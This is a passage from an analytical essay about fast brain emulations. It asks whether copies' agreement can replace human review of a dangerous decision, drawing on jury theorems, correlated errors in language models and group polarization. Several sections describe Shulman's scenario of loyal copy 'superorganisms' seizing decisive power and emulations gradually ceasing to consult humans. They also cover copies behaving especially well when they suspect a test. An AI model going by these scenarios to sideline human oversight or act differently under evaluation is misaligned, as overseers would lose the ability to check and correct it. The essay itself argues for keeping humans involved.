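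Groups have the clearest advantage on puzzles with a provable answer, which one member can demonstrate to the rest. Whether to publish a dangerous method has no provable answer, though the decision involves some questions that do, such as whether the cheap instrument would work. In a later review, Moshman concludes that groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less, depending on their size, their circumstances and how they argue. So a poor discussion could leave the biochemist worse off than studying the question carefully alone.

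At S = 1,000, she could use ten calendar minutes for either a subjective week of study or one ordinary conversation at human speed. Nobody has tested which corrects more errors. She may well undervalue the conversation, since *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* notes that most people, including experts on the psychology of reasoning, underestimate how much groups improve performance on the card task.

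### Why a good prediction is not permission

Longer thought can help the biochemist propose better terms when she asks for permission. She could design a safer way of releasing the method, or find out who would bear the risk and offer them protection. If she spent a subjective year on this, the public might agree to a plan they would have rejected in its first form, but she would still need their agreement.

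Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would consent, and the biochemist might claim the same excuse when nobody can answer her in time. The excuse is weak if she can pause. Unlike an unconscious patient, the public can answer, though slowly, and a representative body could reply within a week.

She also becomes less able to speak for other people the longer she thinks without them. One reader of Christiano's proposal suggested that its simulated people might discover that their real values were partly selfish, and then direct the AI to serve them instead of biological humans. Similarly, after nineteen subjective years of work on protein design, the biochemist might value knowledge more, and safety less, than the people who would live with the result, even if she hadn't become selfish.

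### A few well-prepared questions

Some problems may be too hard for an isolated thinker, however long she has. The essay that calls emulation research net harmful argues that human researchers who keep their AI safety work secret probably won't understand enough to succeed, because the problem is too hard for one person or a small group working alone. The essay does not extend this argument to emulations, but it also applies to Salamon and Shulman's leader if that leader guards its lead by keeping its emulations away from outside critics. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* is even more pessimistic, predicting that academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years would almost certainly waste their talents.

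A fast mind could, however, do the groundwork alone and bring humans only the questions she can't answer herself. Suppose the biochemist works for one calendar day, or 2.7 subjective years, before she contacts anyone. She checks her calculations, reads the public record and reduces forty questions to three. She asks a manufacturer whether its staff really refuse dangerous orders, an outside referee what is wrong with her argument, and the safety board whether she may publish. If her preparation let the board answer in two days instead of seven, she would have all her answers three calendar days after she began.

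This would greatly reduce the burden on human reviewers, since she would send them three questions for 2.7 years of work. It would not solve the problem of a fast rival, because the rival at S = 1,000 in the earlier example would still have about a 94 per cent chance of finishing within those three days.

Her preparation also gives the referee more to read. If she wrote one page of notes each subjective day, she would have about 1,000 pages after a calendar day, and a referee who read 30 pages an hour would need more than 33 hours to finish them. She would have to send him a summary, and she would probably leave out whatever seemed too obvious to mention, such as the need for the expensive instrument.

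He could find such a gap more easily in conversation, by asking her why a small group couldn't do the same thing with cheaper equipment. If she slowed down to S = 1 to talk to him for an hour, she would lose almost six subjective weeks of solitary thought, which is a small loss after 2.7 years of preparation.

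## How much is agreement among copies worth?

The biochemist could show her argument to a thousand copies of herself and have their verdicts the same subjective afternoon, whereas talking to one human referee would take six subjective weeks. If 700 of the copies thought she was right, the strength of that support would depend on how often copies make the same mistakes, and she might overestimate it.

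The mathematics of this question goes back to 1785, when the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem. It applies to a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so learning whether one is right does not change the chance that another is right. On these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time with three voters, about 75 per cent with 11 and about 98 per cent with 101.

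Voters can easily seem independent when they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their errors may still coincide because they heard the same lying witness, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room. For copies, these shared causes include everything that happened to the original before the scan. Locking a thousand copies in separate rooms would stop them from borrowing one another's answers without making their opinions independent.

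### When a thousand opinions count as two

The correlation between errors, written ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 if one copy's error is no guide to another's, and 1 if all copies always err together and by the same amount. Suppose that n copies each estimate how many people a misuse of the protein-design method would kill. If the average squared error of one estimate is σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, the average of all n estimates has a squared error of

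σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have a squared error of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

At ρ = 0.5, a thousand copies count as about two independent people. Half of each copy's squared error comes from something they all share, and half from her own slips. Averaging removes the slips but not the shared error, so the typical error falls by only 29 per cent, whereas a thousand independent people would reduce it by 97 per cent. The first ten copies provide nearly all the benefit, and the other 990 add less than a fifth of an independent opinion.

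The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes, because a vote's result depends on how errors coincide across the whole group, not just within pairs.

### A ceiling on what majorities can achieve

Suppose that on 75 per cent of questions each copy has a 0.7 chance of being right. On the other 25 per cent, suppose something in their shared knowledge misleads them, so each has only a 0.3 chance. One copy is then right 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60 per cent of the time, the same as one of Condorcet's voters.

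Adding copies makes the majority almost certain to be right on the easy questions and almost certain to be wrong on the hard ones. The majority's accuracy therefore cannot exceed 75 per cent, the share of easy questions. Eleven copies are right 71 per cent of the time, and 101 copies come very close to the limit. The correlation between the copies' errors in this example is only 0.125, so even a weak tendency to err together can limit a thousand copies to the accuracy of about eleven independent voters.

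The biochemist cannot tell from the size of the majority which type of question she has asked. About 700 of a thousand copies will choose the correct answer to an easy question, and about 700 will choose the wrong answer to a hard one. If she sees a vote of 700 to 300 and has no other evidence, the odds that the majority is right are three to one. For a thousand independent voters who were each right 60 per cent of the time, the same vote would give odds of more than 10⁷⁰ to one. If she treats her copies as independent voters, she will feel certain of an answer that has a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

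Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, proved the general result behind this example. They treat opinions as independent only once all their common causes and the truth are held fixed. Suppose each person is more likely than not to be right on easy problems, and just as likely to be wrong on hard ones. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy then approaches the proportion of easy problems. In one of their examples, doctors must judge whether a woman is pregnant after her test gives a rare false negative. Calling in more doctors to read the same test result makes a wrong verdict more likely.

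In their theorem, how hard a question is depends on who is judging it. A question about laboratory instruments might be hard for every copy of the biochemist but easy for an engineer, so one engineer could help her more than another thousand copies would.

If hard problems outnumber easy ones, larger groups do worse than smaller ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this is unlikely to last, because a person who noticed that she was usually wrong could reverse her answers. But noticing this requires a record of past failures, which nobody has for new moral questions. Larger groups can also do worse when most problems are easy. If each copy were right 90 per cent of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 45 per cent of the time on the rest, one copy would be right 79 per cent of the time, while the majority of a very large group would be right only 75 per cent of the time.

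These theorems also assume that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. There is a correct answer to whether a cheap instrument could replace the expensive one. Whether moral questions have correct answers is more controversial, and the theorems don't apply to permission at all.

### Do dependent believers add any evidence?

Philosophers have debated whether agreement among people who think alike should count for anything. Kelly wrote in 2010 that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and most others in the debate accepted some version of this principle. Lackey challenged it in 2013. Barnett defends it against her in *Belief Dependence* and gives an account that fits copies well.

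Two students, Beth and Chad, give the same answer in a logic exam because Chad copied it from Beth. Lackey thinks the value of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied. If he checked the answer, or at least considered whether Beth was reliable, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he copied blindly, his opinion is worthless, but Lackey says this is because he formed it irrationally. She thinks neither case requires a special principle about dependence.

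Barnett answers with a case in which everybody is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, and millions of other people judge it by how it struts. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because one of the methods has failed and nothing suggests which. The millions' shared answer therefore deserves no more weight than one person's, even if each of them discovered the method alone.

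He concludes that the value of agreement depends on whether someone could have predicted it. A second person's agreement adds nothing if she was bound to reach the same view as the first, but it is worth something if there was a real chance that she would find a mistake and disagree. This also explains Lackey's case of the student who checks, whose agreement counts because he might have corrected the answer.

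The value of a copy's approval to the biochemist therefore depends on which mistakes the copy could have caught. Suppose her argument has a 5 per cent chance of containing a slip and a 5 per cent chance of being wrong because of a gap in her training, with no chance of both. These numbers are invented. Each copy who rereads the argument has a 50 per cent chance of catching a slip but no chance of noticing the gap. If one copy approves, the chance that the argument is wrong falls from 10 to 7.7 per cent. If ten approve, it falls to 5.3 per cent, and more copies can hardly lower it further. If an outside referee with a 50 per cent chance of noticing the gap also approves, it falls to 2.7 per cent.

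Copies can disagree without being independent. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He disagrees with her one time in six and is usually right if she is, but anyone who knows Beth's answer learns nothing more from his. Similarly, random variation among copies is useful only if each works through the problem separately, so that they make different mistakes. A copy who reads the biochemist's conclusion and usually accepts it adds no evidence by rejecting it on a bad day.

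### Asking the same person twice

No experiment has compared copies of a person, but psychologists have often asked one person the same question twice and averaged the answers. They call the resulting gain in accuracy the "crowd within" or the "wisdom of the inner crowd".

Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people to estimate eight percentages and then, without warning, asked for the estimates again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger after three weeks. They estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as another person's opinion, and a guess three weeks later about a third as much.

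These fractions give a rough estimate of ρ. Averaging two guesses reduces the squared error by a fraction (1 − ρ)/2, or by half if their errors are independent, so the second guess gives 1 − ρ of the benefit of an independent one. If other people's errors were independent, a tenth would imply a ρ of about 0.9, and a third about 0.67. At those values, any number of guesses by one person would be worth at most about 1.1 or 1.5 independent opinions, respectively. Different people's errors are usually correlated too, so the real values of ρ are probably higher.

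The largest study of the effect, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (Van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), points the same way. It used contests held between 2013 and 2015 by Holland Casino, a Dutch company. According to the blog post *Wisdom Of The Inner Crowd*, visitors guessed how many pearls were in a giant champagne glass, and the contests drew about 1.2 million entries. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, especially when time had passed between them. But the average of many guesses by one person was hardly ever better than the average of two guesses by different people.

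According to *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, a later paper on the effect, averaging different people's guesses helps because it cancels random errors and each person's own biases. Someone who guesses twice probably brings the same biases both times, so averaging her guesses cancels mainly the random errors.

People can do somewhat better by deliberately thinking differently the second time. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked people to estimate dates, then told some of them to assume their first answer was wrong, consider why, and estimate again on that basis. Their second estimates were about as accurate as their first, but averaging the two helped more than it did for people who simply guessed again. Averaging helps when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, because their errors partly cancel. The biochemist could give half of her copies the same instruction.

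A person who guesses twice remembers her first guess and tends to stay close to it, which may be why waiting three weeks before the second guess helps. A copy who never saw the first guess should avoid this problem, so the three-week figures are probably the better guide to copies. But those figures come from guesses about quantities. A decision to publish a dangerous method also depends on arguments and values, where a person's habits may be more stable than her numerical guesses.

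### Five copies of one AI model

AI models are the only minds, if they are minds, that researchers can copy exactly and set to debate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared two ways of using five copies of one language model to answer questions. In the vote, each copy answered alone and the most common answer won. In the debate, the copies also started by answering alone, but each then read other copies' answers and could revise its own over two, three or five rounds before the copies voted. Choi, Zhu and Li tested both methods on seven sets of questions with two small models released in 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B.

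The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen, with every copy reading all the others' answers in the debate.

| Test | One copy | Vote of five | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 67.0 |
| School mathematics problems | 87.1 | 94.0 | 83.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of all seven | 72.1 | 76.9 | 70.5 |

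Voting helped most in arithmetic, where a model can know the method and still make a mistake in applying it. It hardly helped in medicine, where a copy that lacks a fact cannot get it from another copy. If the copies' errors in medicine had been independent and all the questions equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 93 per cent of the time, but it was right only 79 per cent of the time. Of the seven tests, the one closest to a question of values checked whether the model preferred the same replies as human raters. Voting raised the score on that test only from 47.7 to 48.7 per cent.

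Llama gained more from voting, which raised its average from 62.0 to 72.4 per cent. Its best form of debate reached 69.9 per cent. On two tests with a larger version of Qwen, voting again did about as well as the best debates.

Choi and colleagues use a model to explain why debate added so little. In the model, each copy shifts towards an answer in proportion to how many copies gave it. The process resembles drawing balls from an urn that holds six white balls, representing the truth, and four black ones. Each ball drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour. After one draw, the white share is 7/11 with probability 0.6 or 6/11 with probability 0.4, which averages 6/10, the same as the starting share. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale. Copies that debate in this way come to agree more often, but on average each is right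 no more often than before. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

The model leaves out the main benefit people hope for from debate, that a good argument will persuade others even when only one person makes it. People solving Wason's card puzzle in groups often reached an answer that none of them had started with. Choi and colleagues estimated how much this kind of persuasion could help by preventing any copy that found the right answer from changing it. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds of debate from 71 to 83 per cent, well above the vote. The experimenters had to know the answers to do this, so it isn't a usable method, but the result suggests that debate among copies could be useful where they can recognise a correct answer once one of them finds it. Emulated scientists could often do this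 with a calculation or a proof, but would find it much harder with a judgment about how the public will use a new method.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make the copies differ by giving them roles. For the medical questions, the copies played a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. Voting then reached 82.4 per cent accuracy and the best debate 84.2, three or four points above the results without roles. In school mathematics, the roles made a single copy less accurate and did not improve the vote. Telling a copy of the biochemist to think like a manufacturer might help her raise objections she would otherwise miss, but it would not give her a manufacturer's knowledge.

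Different AI models also make the same errors more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In another collection, of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

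Models that share errors grade each other poorly. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A copy who refereed the biochemist's paper would miss any errors that the copy and the biochemist shared, for the same reason.

In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm interview the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent received none. Part of this agreement was legitimate, since some applicants were unsuitable. But an applicant whom the models misjudged could not count on the next firm to correct the mistake.

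Emulations may show a similar link between accuracy and shared error. A fast copy has time to correct most of her slips. The errors that remain will mostly be ones her copies share, so the copies' errors will become more correlated as each copy becomes more careful. With the invented numbers used above, an argument free of slips would still be wrong 5.3 per cent of the time, even if a thousand copies approved it. Extra thinking time and extra copies both mainly catch slips, so an emulation who has made full use of one gains less from the other.

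The AI experiments show how copies can come to agree more without becoming more accurate, but they can't be used to estimate ρ for emulated people. The copies in *Debate or Vote* had no separate memories and differed mainly through chance in how they generated text. They couldn't leave the debate to read a book or run a test, as emulated people could. Emulated people might also notice that they were agreeing too easily. Most of the questions in the experiments had a known answer, and the models were small and are now two years old.

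### What copies can do for one another

The most obvious use of copies is checking for slips. If each copy has an even chance of catching a given slip and they work separately, ten copies will miss only about one slip in a thousand. Copies could check the biochemist's calculations before any human saw them, and a human reviewer could then concentrate on her assumptions.

Copies can also divide up work. The biochemist could give each of a hundred copies one of her hundred assumptions to investigate, instead of asking them all whether the method is safe. They would finish in about 45 calendar minutes what would take her three days alone. A copy who had read the manufacturers' screening policies could report facts the others lacked, which would be useful even if she reasoned exactly as they did.

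Many copies are especially useful when a solution is hard to find but easy to check, because only one copy has to find it, as long as the others can recognise it. If each copy has a 5 per cent chance of finding a safer way to release the method, and their attempts are independent, a hundred copies have a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But if their shared training keeps every copy from finding the solution, adding more copies won't help.

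Copies may all begin with the same favourite approach. The biochemist could prevent this by assigning approaches at random, including some she considers unpromising, and by asking some copies to argue that publication would be a disaster. Together they could search more widely than one person could, though only among approaches that she or her copies had thought of.

### How soon would copies become independent?

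Copies begin to have different experiences as soon as they start running, and these will eventually lead them to make different mistakes, though nobody knows how long this would take. For a very crude estimate, let ρ equal the share of a copy's life that she shares with the others. If the original was 40 years old at the scan, copies who have lived apart for one subjective year have ρ = 40/41, or about 0.98. ρ falls to 0.5 after 40 subjective years apart, when a thousand copies would count as two people, and to 0.1 after 360 years, when they would count as ten. At S = 1,000, those periods last about 15 days and a little over four months of calendar time. At S = 5, the first 40 years would take eight calendar years.

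This estimate wrongly treats all years and all questions alike. A copy who spends one subjective year learning to build laboratory instruments might find the cheap substitute at once, although she has nearly all her past in common with the other copies. Her temperament and her sense of which risks are acceptable probably formed much earlier and might change little in a decade. Copies could therefore become independent on technical questions long before they do on moral ones.

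The copies could also keep making similar errors because they share surroundings. If they all read from the same library and work in the same simulated laboratory, a mistake in either will mislead them all, however long ago they diverged. Conversation also makes their views more similar. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who deliberate share their sources, which gives each of them more to go on but makes their judgments less independent. Copies could get both the extra information and independent judgments by writing down their opinions separately before discussing them, and keeping the first answers for comparison.

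An operator could measure how correlated the copies' errors are by giving them unfamiliar questions with known answers. If two copies usually chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, their agreement should count for little. If their wrong answers usually differed, that would be reassuring about similar questions, but less so about a moral problem nobody has faced before, because there are no known answers to test against.

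The biochemist could use the same nine calendar hours to train a copy in instrument-making for a subjective year or to ask human engineers what they think. The copy would understand the method much better by the end, and the biochemist could talk to her without slowing down. But somebody would have to suspect that the argument's weakness lay in the instruments before training the copy, whereas an engineer might mention the cheap substitute unprompted.

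## Would copies come to defer mainly to one another?

After her scan, the biochemist could keep her habit of asking others before acting but stop consulting humans. She used to ask colleagues, friends and officials because they were the people around her. At S = 1,000, the people around her are other emulations. Her own copies are the most convenient to ask because they answer quickly, already know the background and want much the same things.

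Copies could come to defer mainly to one another without anyone deciding to exclude humans. Suppose an emulated scientist puts a hundred questions to others in her first subjective year, ten of them to humans. Her copies' answers mostly turn out well, because most of the questions concern mistakes that a copy can catch, while several of the human answers arrive after she has moved on. The next year she sends humans two questions. A few years later she has a review board of nine copies, which keeps minutes, hears objections and sometimes turns her down. Anyone reading the minutes would see a careful scientist who never acts alone. These numbers are invented, but Sandberg similarly suggests that fast systems will deal mostly with one another.

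Short-lived copies would have even less contact with humans. Hanson expects emulations to do most of their work through "spurs", copies that begin a task and end or retire by the close of the working day. Many of these tasks would take a subjective hour, which is 3.6 seconds of calendar time at S = 1,000. Unless she paused, such a spur would end or retire before a human finished reading her question. Hanson also expects spurs to deal more with one another than with anyone else.

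### Why competition might favour self-sacrifice

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives a reason unrelated to speed for copies to rely on one another. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice herself for the group's shared aims. He argues from economics and evolution that such groups would do better than emulations who each want to go on living.

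One advantage of a superorganism is productivity. People work worse when they are tired, distracted or bored, so an operator could save an emulation's state when she was at her best, start a fresh copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. The operator could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. A member of a superorganism would cooperate with both schemes, whereas an emulation who valued her own continued existence would try to escape them.

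Some people already hold views that might let them accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, not strict identity. On this view, deleting a copy made last night may be no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as another copy carries on. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. The survey only partly supports his point, because it asked about a successor, not a second copy living at the same time. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death. Even someone who cared only about her own future selves would want them to care about one another, because if she cares equally about two copies, her wishes are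 more likely to be fulfilled when each copy also cares equally about both.

Copies with the same aims can also coordinate easily. An operator could test a saved emulation in staged situations and inspect her software until her loyalties were clear. Her copies would begin with those loyalties but might change as they gained experience. Members of a superorganism would prevent this by agreeing to be deleted after a short time and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. Any number of copies could then work together without contracts or police, since each would know what the others wanted.

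Shulman expects competition to spread this arrangement. If anyone may copy emulations, their numbers will grow until wages barely cover the rent of their hardware. A slightly more productive group can then outbid the others for computers, and emulations who insist on surviving can no longer afford the hardware they run on. A country could forbid the practice, but if economies double in weeks, a country that allowed it would soon be far ahead and also readier for war. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90 per cent of the attacker's people. This would be a disaster for people who value their own lives, but a superorganism could use the spoils to build hardware and quickly replace its losses.

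Restoring copies from a saved state could preserve a habit of asking humans. If the saved biochemist always consults the public health authority before taking a risk, the millionth copy will do so as readily as the first. But a new copy won't know what the authority told earlier ones. Suppose a human engineer convinces one copy that a cheap instrument could do the work of an expensive one. The correction will be lost when that copy is gone, unless whoever maintains the saved state accepts it and saves a new version. The engineer therefore has to persuade the maintainer, who may be another copy.

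In Shulman's view, a superorganism could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with copies of one loyal mind, up to one for every other resident. It could use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to impose a permanent tyranny. Both outcomes involve what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority strong enough to overcome any challenge.

The same loyalty could also solve problems that governments can't solve now. Two states that distrust each other could enforce a ban on dangerous technology through joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side's superorganism. Any inspector could raise the alarm on their own. The teams would be allowed to send only short, public messages, which would make secret codes difficult to use, and their operators would regularly restore them to saved states so that they carried no secrets home. States might use such teams to limit the competition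 that would otherwise push emulations to make risky changes to their own minds.

Shulman worries that competition might make emulations' values inhuman before they achieve this, so he recommends choosing, testing and cultivating benevolent early emulations. So even in his hopeful case, humans influence events mainly at the beginning, when they choose whom to scan, and the inspectors who later protect the world are all emulations.

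### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson separates a general argument about evolution from a narrower one about emulations. The general argument is that coordination brings huge gains, shared values make it easier, and sharing values has few drawbacks, so evolution should lead to superorganisms. Hanson replies that in both nature and human organisations, agreement is close on small scales and much weaker on large ones. For example, the parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species do, and people in a firm agree more than people in a nation.

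He also doubts that values are easy to share. A mind may not store its values in something like a small file that an operator can copy into every part of a large system. Parts that adapt to different conditions may develop different values, and finding and removing these differences could take a lot of work. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. He concludes that if more sharing were worthwhile, groups should become somewhat larger than they are now, but not large enough to cover the world.

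Hanson's objection to the narrower argument is that copies who keep returning to one saved state lose what they learn. One copy of the biochemist might master instrument-making and another the manufacturers' screening policies, but there may be no way to merge the two minds. A single template with some training in both subjects might do each job worse than a specialist. Choosing emulations for extreme loyalty might also reduce their mental agility, because evolution has long shaped people to fit into loyal teams and this would push them further.

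Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains anyway. An emulation could agree before copying that the new copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Clans would need property law in any case to protect themselves from other clans. Hanson accepts, however, that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would agree on values more easily and coordinate a bit better.

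His objections weaken the argument that a clan of copies would take over the world. They do less to answer the worry that copies would mainly consult one another, which requires only that copies find one another quicker to ask and easier to trust. His specialists would advise one another better than Shulman's identical copies would, so they might find it easier to manage without humans.

### Trusted clans and low-status humans

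Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. Clans would act together in finance, politics and wage bargaining. They might also coach their members through a voice in the head, drawing on statistics about similar copies. The biochemist could learn how a similar choice had turned out for 500 near-duplicates of herself, which no human adviser could tell her. But she would also need somebody willing to argue with her, and Hanson expects clans to protect their unity by keeping members from arguing or competing with one another.

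Work would bring the biochemist into contact with other clans. *The Age of Em* describes teams whose members are alike in age but differ in sources of information and ways of thinking. *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) predicts that emulations will base their identity more on their team than on their individual personality. An emulated engineer on her team might well know about the cheap instrument. This would reduce the risk of shared error, but he would probably run at her speed, and the team would still not be consulting humans.

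Emulations could also settle some disputes by a method that humans could not use. In one of Hanson's examples, the biochemist wants to show an emulated official that he would agree with her if he knew a secret that she can't reveal. Each puts a spur into a sealed system, where hers explains the secret to his, and the system returns only one bit of information, such as yes or no. No one can make a disposable copy of a biological official, so he would have to hear the secret himself or take her word for it.

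Differences in status would make emulations even less likely to defer to humans. Hanson expects emulations to be grateful to humans but not to respect them. Speed would be a mark of status, partly because fast emulations would hear news first and poor ones would often have to run slowly. Humans would be slower than most emulations and worse at most jobs. An emulation might still ask a human's opinion out of courtesy, but she would find it harder to defer to an adviser who seemed behind the times. Hanson also expects emulations to value order and hierarchy more, and consensus less, than people in rich societies do. These are forecasts about a later economy of emulations, and the first emulated people might be quite different.

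### What happens in like-minded groups

A clan that talked mainly to itself might also become more extreme. After discussion, groups tend to move further in the direction they already favoured, which psychologists call "group polarization". Suppose the copies rate how soon to publish, from 0 (never) to 10 (immediately). If their average rises from 6 before discussion to 8 afterwards, the group has polarized, even if nobody has learned a new fact.

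*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports two discussion exercises, one among American liberals and one among conservatives. In both, members' views became more extreme and more alike, including the views they gave anonymously, so they were not just pretending to agree. Sunstein (2009) argues that this process goes furthest when a group is cut off from outsiders, because members can then dismiss what outsiders know and think. A large difference in speed could cut off a clan from slower humans even without a physical barrier or a rule against contact.

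*The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers* (Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, 2023) reports a later British experiment in which Labour and Conservative supporters discussed a new immigration and asylum policy, in groups randomly assigned to include one party or both. The discussions were 30-minute Zoom conversations with strangers, according to de Kleer's *Echo Chambers Polarize*. Supporters of the two parties ended up further apart on the policy, and more hostile to the other party, after one-party discussions than after mixed ones. The effect on policy views appeared among supporters of both parties, but the effect on hostility came from Labour supporters. Part of the difference may have come from mixed groups becoming milder.

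But discussion often doesn't polarize a group. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examined 372 small groups with 5,736 members in 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings and talk with a moderator present. Counting each group once for every issue, the paper had 2,601 cases, and the group became more extreme in only 45.4 per cent of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average group moved 0.022 towards the middle. Members' opinions became more alike in 59.5 per cent of cases, but usually only slightly.

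Those groups were random mixtures, so they are a poor guide to a clan. The rules of discussion may matter even when everyone starts on the same side. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* tested whether such rules could help, and Hobolt and colleagues cite it for the view that structured discussion makes like-minded groups less extreme. When opponents of immigration in Finland discussed it among themselves under a moderator, they became slightly more favourable to it. Opponents who only filled in the surveys also became more favourable, but by a little less.

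Nobody has tested polarization in copies, and some of its causes would probably affect them more than others. Like-minded strangers often reach the same conclusion for different reasons, so they hear new arguments from one another for what they already believe. Copies fresh from one scan share the same reasons and would have few new arguments to offer one another. They would have more if the biochemist sent a hundred copies to investigate separately and each looked hardest for evidence that publishing was safe.

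The social causes could be stronger in a clan than among strangers. People want approval from their group, and groups with a strong shared identity tend to polarize more. Hobolt and colleagues add that hearing one's own view from others makes one less ambivalent about it. A copy who was 60 per cent sure that publication was right might become 90 per cent sure after hearing the same opinion from a hundred other copies, although their agreement is weak evidence. The clan would also have far longer to talk, since copies at S = 1,000 would live through almost three weeks in the 30 minutes of the British experiment.

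Seeking consensus could make copies defer to one another even more. Luskin and colleagues suggest that groups told to reach a joint decision face more pressure to agree. Deliberative Polls give no such instruction, and they discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion. A clan of copies could adopt the same rules and appoint a copy as moderator. But the polls also rely on balanced briefings and panels of experts, and if copies wrote the briefings themselves, the briefings would lack the slower humans' perspective.

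### Reasons to keep asking humans

The biochemist would know that the clan were copies of her, so she could avoid treating their agreement as extra evidence, just as a scientist does not trust a measurement more after repeating it a thousand times on a faulty balance. She would probably remember this when deciding whether to publish a dangerous method, but she would be less likely to remember it as she gradually came to rely on the clan for advice on small questions.

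Other emulations would also have reason to distrust a clan that reviewed its own work. Hanson expects nepotism within clans to be a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and to require strong rules against it. He thinks it could undermine trust in professional experts, who might favour their own copies. Before accepting the biochemist's claim that her method was safe, a rival clan might therefore demand a referee from outside her clan, though not necessarily a human one.

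Operators could choose people for their loyalty to humans. Shulman's methods of testing and restoring a saved state would work for this loyalty as well as for loyalty to a clan. A tester could tell an emulation that a human board would take a week to answer, offer her quick approval from her copies, and see which she chose. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests that they can't tell from reality, and to behave especially reliably in unusual situations because they suspect a test. This would help with the decision to publish, which is plainly unusual, but not with routine questions. An operator who insisted on loyalty to humans would also get work done more slowly than competitors who didn't.

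Early emulations would have personal ties to humans too. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be done on people at the peak of their careers. Such a person might leave behind a husband, grown children, former students and an institute whose rules she helped write, and her emulation would care what they thought without a rule requiring it.

Copying would strain these ties even if her affection never weakened. Suppose a thousand copies each want an hour's conversation with her husband, and he gives them 40 hours a week. He would need 25 weeks to speak to all of them. If a copy kept running between conversations, she would live through about two and a half years at S = 5, or almost 480 years at S = 1,000. One copy could speak to him for the rest and report back, but most of them would then know him only through her account. Copies that pause often would maintain these ties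 for longer in their own experience. Hanson expects emulations eventually to divide between those who remember the human era and those who don't.

### Whose consensus counts?

Even if the copies gave excellent advice, they could not give permission on other people's behalf. If a malicious group used the biochemist's method, the victims would be biological humans. The copies on her review board would be in no direct danger, because proteins cannot poison software.

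A vote that included both humans and emulations would not settle the matter unless everyone first agreed how to count. Hanson thinks one vote per emulation works badly because a clan could make more copies before an election. He thinks weighting votes by speed is feasible, although it would require intrusive monitoring. He is discussing government among emulations, but weighting by speed would have striking results if humans voted too. *3. Uploading* proposes instead that all copies of a person share one vote. The table applies each rule to a thousand copies at S = 1,000 and a city of a million biological humans.

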